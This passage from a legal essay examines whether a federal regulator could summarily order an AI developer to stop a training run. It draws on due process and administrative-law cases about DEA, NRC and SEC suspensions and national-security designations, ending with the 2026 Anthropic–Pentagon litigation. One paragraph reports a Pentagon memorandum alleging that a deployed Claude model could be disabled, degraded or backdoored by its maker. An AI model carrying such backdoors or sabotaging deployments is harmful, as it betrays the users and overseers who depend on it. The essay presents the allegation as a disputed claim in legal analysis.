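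A board can postpone the hearing on the order itself for "good cause", but only for as long as due process allows. The NRC had in mind cases in which its own investigators or the Justice Department needed more time. The 1990 proposal did not allow such a delay for the motion to set aside immediate effectiveness, so a recipient should still get a fairly quick check of whether the agency has adequate evidence.

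Oncology Services Corporation waited much longer for its full hearing. It ran cancer clinics in Pennsylvania that treated patients by placing a small radioactive source inside the body. On 16 November 1992, staff at one clinic sent a patient back to her nursing home with the source still in her abdomen. The NRC inspected two of the company's other clinics in December. On 20 January 1993, it suspended the licence for this treatment at six of the company's clinics with immediate effect, citing a "significant corporate management breakdown".

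After the company asked for a hearing, the NRC staff asked the board three times to delay the case so the staff could finish investigating, and the board agreed each time. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (1994), these postponements delayed discovery until early December 1993. The company petitioned the commissioners over the first postponement, and they voted 5–0 to take up the petition, according to the NRC. The commissioners later affirmed the second postponement. A year after the suspension, the board was still deciding which issues the hearing would cover.

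In *Mallen*, the Supreme Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days, partly because Congress had set that limit and a grand jury had already examined the evidence. Oncology Services had neither protection. The NRC had strong evidence of a serious failure at one clinic, because a patient had gone home with a radioactive source inside her. It is less clear that this justified closing a treatment programme at six clinics for so long without a full hearing. If an agency needs most of a year to complete its investigation, the company can also fairly argue that the agency did not yet know enough to justify so broad an order.

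Oncology Services also argued that parts of the order had no legal basis because no rule required steps such as regular company-wide safety audits. It said that punishing it for breaking an unwritten standard violated due process. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board refused to rule for the company. The regulation lets the NRC act on hazardous conditions as well as violations, and the board reasoned that an agency with such a broad safety mandate can't write a rule in advance for every problem. This lets a regulator address unforeseen dangers, although a company has a stronger objection when the agency penalizes it for past conduct than when it is only told to stop.

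## What authority, findings and court review does administrative law demand?

Oncology Services' complaint about unwritten standards concerned the limits of the agency's power, so a fair hearing would not have resolved it. Administrative law allows several objections of this kind. Even if a summary stop order satisfies due process, a court can set it aside because Congress never authorized it or because the agency explained it badly.

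### Did Congress grant the power?

Under section 558(b) of the APA, part of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, an agency can issue an order only within the jurisdiction Congress has delegated to it and "as authorized by law". The Friday order therefore needs a statute that covers the training of AI models, however serious the danger is.

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find the agency's view persuasive. Congress can still leave a judgment to an agency, for example by letting it act when it finds an "imminent danger". The court then decides how far that discretion extends and whether the agency used it reasonably. An AI regulator would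 have some latitude in judging how capable a model is, but much less in interpreting the word "imminent".

Judges have also become less willing to accept an agency's changing interpretations of its own rules. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled for a Louisiana pharmacy whose federal registration the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had cancelled. According to Bloomberg Government's *Fifth Circuit Rejects DEA Action Against Pharmacy Over Opioids* (2026), the DEA lost because it had changed how it interpreted its rules. That case concerned a final penalty, but an agency that reinterprets its rules during an emergency could face the same objection.

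Courts are stricter still when an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance. Under the major questions doctrine, which a Supreme Court majority first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the agency must point to clear authorization from Congress. This requirement applies even in a real emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned evictions across much of the country. It relied on a 1944 law that allows measures against the spread of disease, such as fumigation and pest extermination. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court let a ruling against the ban take effect because it considered the law too weak a basis for such a broad power.

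Presidents face similar limits. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held 6–3 that a 1977 emergency statute allowing the President to regulate imports did not allow him to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

A court would probably consider how much power the agency was claiming, even if a government lawyer argued that an order to one AI company is a much smaller matter than a ban on evictions. The order would rest on a claim that the agency may halt AI development at all. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, concluded that the doctrine would require new legislation before agencies could make developers seek approval for their models. They thought existing emergency powers might be enough in a true emergency, but the tariff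 ruling makes relying on those powers riskier.

Courts sometimes find that Congress granted a power by implication. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes a Ninth Circuit case in which the Federal Communications Commission had revoked a telecommunications company's operating certificates. The majority presumed that a power to grant a licence includes a power to revoke it, unless the statute indicates otherwise. Judge Carlos Bea dissented because he found no authority for the revocation. A court could not use the majority's presumption to infer a power to stop AI training if the regulator does not license that training. And a power to revoke a licence after a hearing does not obviously include a power to suspend it before one.

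### What changes if the activity needs a licence?

Before an agency begins proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, section 558(c) of the APA also requires it to give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify doing so and an opportunity "to demonstrate or achieve compliance". A company that has broken a rule by accident can therefore fix the problem and keep its licence.

The agency can skip both steps if the violation was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. "Public interest" could cover almost anything an agency wants to do. But these exceptions remove only the protections in section 558(c). The agency still needs a statute that lets it suspend the licence before a hearing, and must satisfy due process.

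The APA defines a licence as almost any form of federal permission, including a permit, certificate, registration or charter. A developer does not need federal permission to start a training run, so section 558(c) would not apply to the Friday order. If Congress created a licence for large training runs, its protections would apply automatically. Under section 559, a later statute overrides these parts of the APA only if it does so expressly. If a licensed developer applied in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity, the old licence would remain valid until the agency decided, so the agency could not end a training run by failing to act on the application.

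For most other orders of this kind, the APA requires very little procedure in advance. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV Corporation* (1990), the Supreme Court held that judges may not add procedural steps to an informal agency decision merely because they would make it fairer. Any extra steps must come from the Constitution, another statute or the agency's own rules. The APA's main check on a summary stop order is a court's later review of the agency's reasons.

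### What reasons must an urgent order give?

Section 706 of the APA requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. The agency has to show that it looked at the relevant evidence, considered the important aspects of the problem and drew a rational connection between the facts and its choice. It does not have to show that it made the best decision. It must defend the order with the reasons its decision-maker had and with the record, meaning the material before the agency at the time, and its lawyers cannot supply a better justification later.

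An official acting within hours will have a short record and little time to write. DEA cases are the best guide to how courts deal with this, because the agency has issued urgent orders for more than fifty years. Pharmacies and wholesalers need a DEA registration to handle controlled drugs such as opioids. The DEA can suspend a registration before a hearing if it finds "an imminent danger to the public health or safety". The suspension lasts until the case ends, the agency withdraws it or a court dissolves it.

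The government lost *Norman Bridge Drug Company v. Banner* (1976) in the Fifth Circuit. On 11 November 1974, DEA agents entered a pharmacy in Montgomery, Alabama, and packed up its controlled drugs in front of customers. The pharmacy's president, Roy Vann, had pleaded guilty six months earlier to illegally selling controlled drugs. The conviction was for 100 diet pills, and all the illegal sales in the indictment were to one person. The DEA had also known of errors in the pharmacy's records for seven months, and Vann had stopped filling prescriptions himself after June.

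A district judge ordered the DEA to return the drugs the next morning. The lead agent had already taken them to another city, and he kept them for a week on the advice of government lawyers. At a hearing on 21 November, the government called no witnesses and argued that the court should leave the DEA's finding alone. The judge blocked the suspension. The Fifth Circuit upheld the order to return the drugs and a $500 contempt fine for disobeying it. The court reasoned that officials who really feared an imminent danger would have given prompt notice and held a prompt hearing.

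The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reached the opposite result in *Cardinal Health, Inc. v. Holder* (2012). On 2 February 2012, the DEA suspended a warehouse in Lakeland, Florida, owned by Cardinal Health, one of the country's largest drug wholesalers. The company sued the next day, and Judge Reggie Walton temporarily blocked the suspension. Both sides then sent him sworn statements about whether the warehouse was dangerous. He set them all aside because he could not tell whether the DEA had relied on what they contained when it acted. The suspension order was too brief to review by itself, so he sent the case back to the DEA for the full record and a further explanation.

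The head of the DEA, Michele Leonhart, supplied both, and Walton let the suspension stand on 29 February. Most Florida pharmacies that bought oxycodone, an addictive opioid, from the warehouse received about 5,300 doses a month, but one had received almost 138,000. Leonhart had evidence that more than 25 other pharmacies were buying unusually large amounts. The DEA had suspended the same warehouse in 2007 over similar failures, and the company had promised to improve. It had since stopped supplying two of its four largest customers and reduced sales to the others, but Leonhart explained why this did not reassure her. The DEA issued the suspension more than three months after inspecting the warehouse, but Walton accepted the delay because the agency had spent that time studying what it found.

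In the order, the DEA claimed that sales to the four pharmacies had risen by 803% in a year, but it had compared two months of one year with all of the next. Walton called the figure misleading and relied on the other evidence. He also thought review of an urgent order "must be correspondingly relaxed", partly because Congress had not defined imminent danger precisely.

Evidence of continuing danger, as well as delay, helps explain why the two cases came out differently. In Montgomery the danger seemed to have largely passed, and the government offered no evidence that it continued. In Florida the agency showed that the warehouse's controls were still failing and explained what it had been doing during the delay.

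Walton allows agencies to give a second explanation, but only within limits. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, a 2020 immigration case, the Supreme Court held that an agency may elaborate on its original reasons but must make a new decision if it wants to rely on new ones. A regulator that stops a training run because of one test result therefore cannot defend that order with a different result obtained later, and would have to issue a second order.

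### When the danger and the remedy do not match

Congress has since narrowed the DEA's discretion. An imminent danger now requires a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse if the registration stays in force. This change weakens one of Walton's reasons for relaxed review, and the same court was much less lenient in a recent decision.

In *Adya LLC v. U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2026), Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered the suspension of SmartCareRx, a pharmacy in Orlando, Florida. The DEA had investigated the pharmacy for about a year, then waited more than four months after the investigation ended before suspending it in late December 2025. The agency never explained how the danger could be imminent when it had waited that long to act.

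The DEA's evidence also had gaps. It alleged that an employee had handed opioids to a suspected drug dealer in the car park on 14 March, but by the agency's own account the pharmacy did not receive those drugs until 18 March. It also alleged that about forty patients were fictitious. It listed them only by initials, which made the claim hard to rebut, but the pharmacy still found possible matches for many of them in public records.

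McFadden also criticized the order's breadth. The DEA had accused the pharmacy of mishandling three drugs but stopped it from dispensing every controlled drug. A regulation allowed a narrower suspension, and the agency gave no reason for rejecting one. On 23 March 2026, he blocked the suspension for all but those three drugs. An AI regulator with evidence about only one training run would likewise need to explain why it had ordered the company to stop all of them.

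SmartCareRx also had a strong due process claim. It had asked for a hearing in mid-January, but the DEA had not scheduled one and at first told the court that it had no judges to hold it. McFadden thought the statute might well provide a fair procedure, but the DEA was not following it. An agency that issues summary orders needs people available to hear objections to them.

Emergency rules can also fail for lack of evidence. Unlike an order against a named company, a rule binds everyone it describes, and an agency must normally publish a proposed rule for comment. It can skip that step for "good cause". In 2025 federal officials used this exception to restrict commercial driving licences for people from other countries, citing road safety, but conceded that they lacked enough evidence to link a driver's home country to safety. The D.C. Circuit (2025) found that the challengers would probably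 win on this point. A regulator that wanted to stop every training run above a certain size would face the same problem, because its order would really be a rule.

### Can an agency keep renewing a short order?

Congress often limits summary powers by restricting how long an order can last. *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), a U.S. Supreme Court case, arose after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to get around such a limit. A statute let the SEC suspend trading in a company's shares without notice "for a period not exceeding ten days". The SEC suspected manipulation of Canadian Javelin's shares and suspended trading on 29 April 1975. It then issued one order after another, 37 in all, until 2 May 1976. An earlier series of orders had lasted almost fourteen months.

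Samuel Sloan, a shareholder, won a Supreme Court ruling that the SEC could summarily suspend trading for no more than ten days over a single set of circumstances, even if it reconsidered the need every ten days. Justice William Rehnquist called summary suspension "an awesome power" that required a clear mandate from Congress. The same law required notice and a hearing for longer suspensions, so the summary power was meant only to give the SEC time to prepare another measure, such as a request for an injunction.

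The SEC pointed out that it had read the statute this way since 1944 and that a Senate committee had approved. The Court was not persuaded, because an agency does not gain a power by using it for a long time. Nor was it persuaded by the complaint that injunctions take time and evidence, because Congress had decided that ten days was long enough to gather the evidence.

The decision left room for a second suspension if the SEC discovered a new scheme. A regulator with the power to halt training runs for ten days could therefore act again on new evidence of a different danger, but probably not on the same test result. The Court based its decision on the statute and did not decide Sloan's due process claim. Justice William Brennan, who agreed with the result, thought a year's suspension without a hearing also plainly violated due process. He noted that one SEC suspension had lasted thirteen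 years.

### When can the company go to court?

The APA allows a company to challenge "final agency action", or any other action that a statute makes reviewable. An action is generally final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The leading case on orders is *Sackett v. EPA* (2012). Michael and Chantell Sackett had put dirt and rock on a plot in Idaho where they planned to build a house. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that the plot contained protected wetlands and ordered them to restore it. The agency refused their request for a hearing. The government said they risked fines up to $75,000 a day.

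The EPA argued that the Sacketts should wait to challenge the order until the agency sued to enforce it. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The order imposed a legal duty and exposed the couple to higher fines, and the EPA had finished deciding whether the plot was wetland. The Sacketts could not start an enforcement case themselves, and their potential fines grew each day they waited.

A summary stop order is less clearly final than the order in *Sackett*, because the agency has promised to reconsider it after a hearing. In *Adya*, both sides agreed that the DEA's suspension was only preliminary, and McFadden noted that a binding order is not necessarily final. SmartCareRx could sue anyway because the drug statute expressly lets a court dissolve a suspension. The DEA also argued that courts could not review suspensions because they were left to its discretion. McFadden disagreed because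 the requirement of imminent danger gave him a standard to apply.

If the statute didn't mention judicial review, a developer would have to persuade the court that an order stopping its computers was final enough to review. It would have a reasonable argument, because no later agency decision could restore the hours lost before the hearing. But it might spend the first week arguing about finality instead of the danger the order was meant to address. Congress could avoid this problem by naming a court and a deadline, as it did for banks when it barred most other suits against their regulators. It has also removed some decisions from the APA altogether, including most on export controls.

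The Supreme Court held in *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993) that a company can challenge an otherwise final order in court without first appealing to a higher official in the agency, unless a statute requires that appeal or the agency's own rules require it and suspend the order in the meantime. If an agency keeps a stop order in effect during an internal appeal, therefore, only a statute can require the company to complete that appeal before suing.

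The DEA's internal hearing offers even less immediate help. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia (2019) noted that the agency's own judges cannot review an immediate suspension, so only a district court can lift it early. At the NRC, by contrast, the agency's own board considers the objection first.

### Penalties that make a challenge too dangerous

A right to court review offers little protection if a company risks ruin by using it. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court considered Minnesota laws that cut railway rates. A railway employee who charged more than the legal passenger fare could go to prison for up to five years. The railways could test the laws only by breaking them, and no employee could reasonably be expected to risk prison to do so. The Court held that penalties this severe were unconstitutional because they had the same effect as barring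 the railways from court.

The D.C. Circuit applied this principle to modern orders in *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010). The EPA can issue an order without a prior hearing that requires a company to clean up hazardous waste. If the company refuses, the EPA can sue to enforce the order, or do the work itself and sue for the cost. A company that refused could owe up to $37,500 a day and as much as three times the government's costs. General Electric argued that these penalties left companies no real choice but to obey.

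The court upheld the system. A company that refused would get a full court hearing before it had to pay anything, and it would owe penalties only if the judge found that it had refused wilfully and "without sufficient cause". Even then, the judge could reduce the penalties. General Electric also complained that receiving an order hurt a company's share price and made borrowing more expensive. The court replied that investors and lenders caused those losses, so the losses were not a deprivation of property by the EPA.

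The decision helps a regulator less than it first appears. The EPA's system was fair because a company with a good objection could refuse to comply until a judge had heard it. A regulator trying to stop a dangerous training run needs immediate compliance, which means large penalties for even a few hours' defiance. Those penalties are easier to defend if the company can comply first and still get a judge's decision quickly.

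### Attacks on the agency itself

Companies sometimes argue that an agency has no right to judge them, for example because its judges are too well protected from dismissal by the President. In *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court let a maker of police body cameras take such a claim directly to a district court. Congress had provided for review in a court of appeals after the agency finished, but by then the company would already have gone through the proceeding it said was illegitimate. The claim also had little to do with the merits of the agency's case and lay outside the agency's expertise.

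Under *Axon*, a party can go straight to court only with claims about the agency's structure or existence. A developer arguing that its model is safe still has to use the ordinary route. Claims that do reach court early can still fail, and courts have divided over the most common one. In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit upheld injunctions that stopped the National Labor Relations Board from pursuing SpaceX and two other companies. Faced with a similar challenge, the Eleventh Circuit refused to stop a DEA case against Goodson because a 2025 precedent, *Walmart*, had already rejected a nearly identical argument about administrative judges.

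A company subject to a summary stop order can be worse off if a court halts the agency's proceedings but leaves the order in force, because the company loses the hearing that might have ended the order. It would need to ask the court to suspend the order as well.

The SEC used its own judges to impose a $300,000 penalty for fraud on George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he was entitled to a jury in federal court, because the claim resembled a common-law fraud suit and the penalty was meant to punish and deter, a kind of remedy traditionally imposed by courts of law.

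Unlike a punitive fine, a stop order prevents future conduct. It resembles an injunction, which judges have always issued without juries, so *Jarkesy* is a weak argument against the order itself. *Jarkesy* matters more for the fines that enforce the order, because an agency that fined a developer for ignoring it might have to prove the violation to a jury. The government could reply that Congress may let agencies enforce some newly created public duties themselves, an exception that *Jarkesy* narrowed but did not abolish. The safer design is to have the agency issue the order and ask a federal court to impose any fine.

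### Will the court suspend the order in the meantime?

A company that sues must still obey the order while the case continues, unless a judge suspends it. The Supreme Court set out four factors for granting a stay in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a deportation case: a strong showing of likely success, irreparable harm, injury to others, and the public interest. The first two matter most, and the last two merge when the government is the opposing party. Judge Greene used nearly the same factors when he blocked the FDIC's suspension of a banker. A company that starts in a district court usually asks for a preliminary injunction instead of a stay, and may seek a temporary restraining order to cover the first days. Section 705 of the APA also lets a court postpone an agency action to prevent irreparable injury.

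Losing money does not usually count as irreparable harm, because a court can order someone to repay it. But a company generally cannot recover damages from the federal government for a bad order, so judges give such losses some weight. That was not enough in *Cardinal Health*, where the company had annual revenue of $102 billion, its other warehouses were open, and it gave only vague predictions of lost customers. Walton noted that courts had repeatedly refused to treat a loss of under 1% of sales as irreparable. SmartCareRx had lost hundreds of customer profiles and feared it would have to lay off staff, yet McFadden still called irreparable harm the closer question and said the pharmacy "just manages to clear the bar". A large AI developer would probably be treated more like Cardinal Health, and would need specific evidence of the lasting harm a week's delay would cause.

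A company seeking an injunction can strengthen its public-interest argument by offering a narrower safeguard. SmartCareRx had volunteered to stop dispensing the three suspect drugs, so McFadden could protect the rest of its business without much risk to the public. He also required a $30,000 bond and said the injunction would end when the DEA made its final decision, which gave the agency a reason to decide quickly.

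A court can delay relief to protect public safety even when a challenger wins. Notice & Comment describes a D.C. Circuit decision about a rule requiring airports to screen their workers. The court held that the Transportation Security Administration should have invited public comments, but it did not strike the rule down immediately because doing so might create security risks.

Courts have sometimes issued their first ruling on a DEA suspension within a day and sometimes after months. In one of the quicker rulings, a Louisiana judge temporarily restored the registration of Morris & Dickson, a wholesaler serving 17 states, six days after the DEA suspended it (Associated Press, 2018). The slowest decision to stop an order came in SmartCareRx's case, partly because the company asked the judge to hold its first request while both sides prepared fuller arguments. Richie Enterprises, a wholesaler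 that had lost 60,000 oxycodone pills in an alleged phishing scheme, waited two months to sue, based on the dates in *Richie Enterprises LLC v. Bondi*, a case summary with the court's docket (Hefter, 2026).

| Company | Suspension | First ruling on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman Bridge | 11 November 1974 | 12 November 1974 | Blocked |
| Cardinal Health | 2 February 2012 | 3 February 2012 | Blocked until 29 February, then left in force |
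| Morris & Dickson | 2 May 2018 | 8 May 2018 | Blocked |
| SmartCareRx | Late December 2025 | 23 March 2026 | Blocked except for three drugs |
| Richie Enterprises | 30 January 2026 | 14 April 2026 | Left in force |

These early rulings often settle the dispute in practice. Norman Bridge kept its registration for more than a year until the DEA revoked it, and by then the government's appeal against the injunction was moot. Cardinal Health lost, but the temporary order had kept its warehouse open for almost four weeks. Some training runs could finish in that time, so a regulator could win its case after the run it wanted to stop was already complete.

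A court's refusal to pause the government's action can be just as decisive for the company. When a court denied the AI developer Anthropic a stay in a national security dispute, the government's action stayed in force while the case continued. Richie also failed to get its suspension lifted at the start. The judge promised to decide quickly on a longer injunction, but the docket shows no ruling before Richie dropped its suit on 24 June, almost five months after the DEA suspended it.

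## Does national security excuse the government from giving notice?

In the dispute that led to Anthropic's failed request for a stay, the Pentagon cited national security and cut the company out of defence work without first showing it the evidence. Federal appeals courts had by then spent about 25 years developing a rule for such cases. A claim of national security does not by itself excuse the government from giving notice. Before the decision becomes final, the government must tell the target what it intends to do, hand over the unclassified evidence and let the target respond, at least in writing. Officials can keep classified evidence secret. They can postpone notice and the target's response only if they show why a warning in that particular case would do harm.

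None of these cases involved an order to stop developing AI. The Pentagon refused to buy from Anthropic and, for a time, tried to stop its contractors from dealing with the company, but Anthropic could keep training models. The government came closer to a stop order with an export letter in June 2026. The Anthropic rulings still matter for summary stop orders because two courts looked at almost the same events and disagreed about whether the government had to give notice first.

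### Iranian exiles, an Oregon charity and four wind farms

In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), two Iranian opposition groups challenged the Secretary of State's designation of them as a single foreign terrorist organization. The designation let the government freeze their money in American banks and made it a crime to give them material support. The council had an office in Washington and claimed an interest in a small bank account, which was enough of a presence in the country for it to invoke the Constitution. The State Department had assembled its evidence without telling either group.

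The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that this violated due process. Judge Bradley Garcia restated the ruling in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). The Secretary had to notify the groups once she had reached a "tentative determination", disclose the unclassified material and let them rebut it. She could wait until after the designation only if she made a "showing of particularized need". The government had argued that national security always justified waiting. The court replied that security could affect what the groups were allowed to see, but did not necessarily justify hearing from them only after the designation.

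The court cited a 1988 case as an example of sufficient need. The State Department had closed a foreign mission, the Palestine Information Office, without a prior hearing, and the court had upheld the closure because international relations were so changeable that the government had to act promptly. The court could not see how warning the two Iranian groups would have done similar damage to foreign policy. One of the groups later asked the State Department to lift its designation and submitted evidence. In 2010 the court held that this process was also inadequate because the group had no chance to answer the unclassified evidence against it.

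*Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (Ninth Circuit, 2012) concerned an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury froze in February 2004 while it investigated links to terrorism. The Treasury formally designated the charity that September. The charity could write to the Treasury during those months, but it had timely notice of only one of the three reasons for the investigation. The court held that the Treasury should have given all of its reasons and offset its use of classified evidence, for example by providing an unclassified summary or giving access to a lawyer with a security clearance.

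The charity still lost on due process, because the court concluded that better procedures would not have changed the result. But the court also held that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, required the Treasury to obtain a warrant for the freeze. A regulator that physically seized a developer's computers would face the same argument, but it would have a better chance of avoiding that argument if it ordered the developer to switch them off instead.

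*Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) is the case closest to a stop order. Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese nationals. In March 2012 it bought four small companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, in and around restricted Navy airspace. In July the Committee, a group of federal officials that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop construction. In September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies within 90 days.

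Ralls had met the committee and answered its questions, but nobody had shown the company even the unclassified evidence. The government argued that Ralls had taken the risk by completing the purchase without first asking for clearance. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, writing for the D.C. Circuit, rejected this argument because Ralls had acquired full property rights under state law when the sale closed. Due process therefore entitled Ralls to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before the President took those rights away. The court sent the challenge to the July construction halt back to a lower court without deciding it, so *Ralls* does not settle whether the committee could stop the work before explaining why.

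### Two Chinese companies on the same list

The D.C. Circuit returned to the rule twice in August 2026. Each year the Secretary of Defense must publish a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, but the statute does not require him to warn a company before listing it. A listed company cannot get contracts from the Departments of Defense or Homeland Security, or various kinds of support from the Department of Energy.

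Hesai makes sensors that use light to measure distance, mostly for driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars. The Secretary listed it in January 2024, and it sued that May. In October, while the case was pending, he withdrew the listing and immediately listed Hesai again on new evidence, which he had not shown the company. On 18 August 2026 the court ruled that this violated due process.

Hesai first had to show that it had lost something the Constitution protects. No company has a right to win a government contract, and damage to reputation is not by itself a loss of liberty. Hesai relied on the stigma-plus doctrine, under which harm to reputation counts if it comes with a change in legal status. The doctrine grew out of a 1971 Supreme Court case in which a police chief had notices posted in every liquor shop in a Wisconsin town, forbidding sales to a named woman. The notices disgraced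 her and took away a right her neighbours still had.

The Defense Department did not dispute that the list harmed Hesai's reputation, but argued that Hesai had not named any contract or grant it wanted and could not get. Garcia answered that losing the right to be considered for them was enough, just as nobody had asked whether the woman in the Wisconsin case planned to buy alcohol.

The department's more specific reason for secrecy was that a company that knew a listing was coming might hide its links to the Chinese government, for instance by moving assets into new entities. The same kind of argument succeeded in *Calero-Toledo*, where the owner could have defeated the seizure by sailing the yacht away. But the department never explained how Hesai, a publicly traded company, would hide its links, or how more warning would have given it a new incentive to do so when it was already on the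 list. And giving Hesai a chance to reply to the evidence would not have let it escape a listing.

The lower court had ruled against Hesai because the company had not identified evidence that would have changed the outcome. The D.C. Circuit held that Hesai did not have to do so. When an agency skips a required procedure altogether, the court will not treat the mistake as harmless if there is "any uncertainty at all" about its effect. Hesai had also lost the chance to respond to the department's evidence, some of which was new in October. This standard is considerably more generous than the one in *Al Haramain*, so a company's chance of winning on missing notice may depend on which appeals court hears the case.

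Hesai won very little in practice. The court sent the case back to the Secretary and left the listing in place while he corrected the procedure, as it had done for the Iranian groups. By then he had also put Hesai on the June 2026 list. If a court handled a stop order this way, a developer could prove that the government had violated the Constitution and still have its computers switched off while officials held the overdue hearing.

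Four days before the *Hesai* ruling, the drone maker DJI lost a similar due process claim. The Secretary had listed DJI repeatedly since October 2022, each time without advance notice. Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, explained that DJI had chosen the harder version of stigma-plus, which requires a stigma so severe that it largely shuts a company out of its business. DJI had lost some large customers, but by its own account it still led the market. DJI mentioned that it could not contract with the Defense Department but did not develop the point into an argument, so it forfeited the version that worked for Hesai.

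The court in the DJI case did not decide how much notice a listed company should get, because it went no further than the question of whether due process applied. DJI won on a different issue, the evidence that it contributed to the Chinese defence industry, and the case went back for further proceedings.

### Five days in 2026

Anthropic makes the Claude AI models, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". According to the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

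On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use another law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

At 3:47 p.m. that Friday, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", and that the decision was final.

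Officials completed the paperwork afterwards. On 2 March, Emil Michael, an under secretary, finished a four-page memorandum explaining the risk. Hegseth signed formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

Hegseth's ultimatum had given Anthropic three days' warning of what would happen if it refused the contract term, but this was a poor substitute for notice of a case against the company. The ultimatum did not mention that officials thought Anthropic might sabotage its own product, which is roughly what a supply chain designation means, so the company had no accusation to answer.

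Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had invoked two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code applies to sensitive national security systems, and a company can challenge a designation under it in federal district court. Section 4713 of title 41 applies more generally to information technology that agencies buy, and Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over challenges under it.

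| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Advance notice to the company under the statute | Not required | Required, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| What Anthropic challenged | Both social media directives and the designation | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
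| Early ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, 26 March | Stay refused, 8 April |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | Against Anthropic, 25 September |

### The California ruling: a mistake that a meeting could have fixed

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California blocked the government's actions on 26 March. On 27 August she gave Anthropic summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, on most of its claims. She found that the company had a protected liberty interest and that the government should have heard from it before acting.

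Section 3252 does not require officials to notify the company in advance. Lin presumed this was because Congress had foreign adversaries in mind, most of whom have no due process rights. But the Constitution required notice when the Pentagon used the statute against an American company, and the government had shown no urgency that would excuse the lack of it. Urgency was hard to argue because the government planned to keep using Claude for up to six months and was still negotiating a contract after the designation.

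The government could reasonably reply that, to manage a risk, a department might need to stop new purchases immediately but take time to replace the software it already uses. Even so, it is hard to see why the Pentagon could not have spent a few days of those six months listening to the company.

Lin also found a serious risk of error. In the memorandum, Michael had written that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could "degrade" as the company introduced new data, and that it might contain backdoors. But Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

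In court the government backed away from the claim about access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin reasoned that Anthropic could have corrected this technical misunderstanding if the Pentagon had told it about the concern beforehand. *Loudermill* likewise required a short exchange before a dismissal because the person accused often knows the facts best. An official who wants to stop a training run could easily make a similar mistake, because the developer usually knows much more about how its systems work.

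The procedural question was unusually easy in this case because the memorandum was written after both social media directives, so it could not have been the basis for them, and Anthropic did not see the determination or its supporting documents until after it sued. The Pentagon also conceded procedural errors under section 3252, and Lin found that they were not harmless.

Lin also ruled for the company on several other grounds. She held that the actions violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The ban on all commercial dealings with military contractors went beyond any power in the statute. Just Security, a legal publication, had argued that Hegseth's statements went far beyond his authority. Lawfare reported that the government conceded at a July hearing that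 it had no authority beyond the covered purchases. Lin set the actions aside and issued an injunction, but she ruled for the government on a separation-of-powers claim and for some agencies that had done nothing relevant or had taken only interim measures.

She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude. Everyone in the case agreed that it could choose its own AI supplier.

### The Washington ruling: notice afterwards was enough

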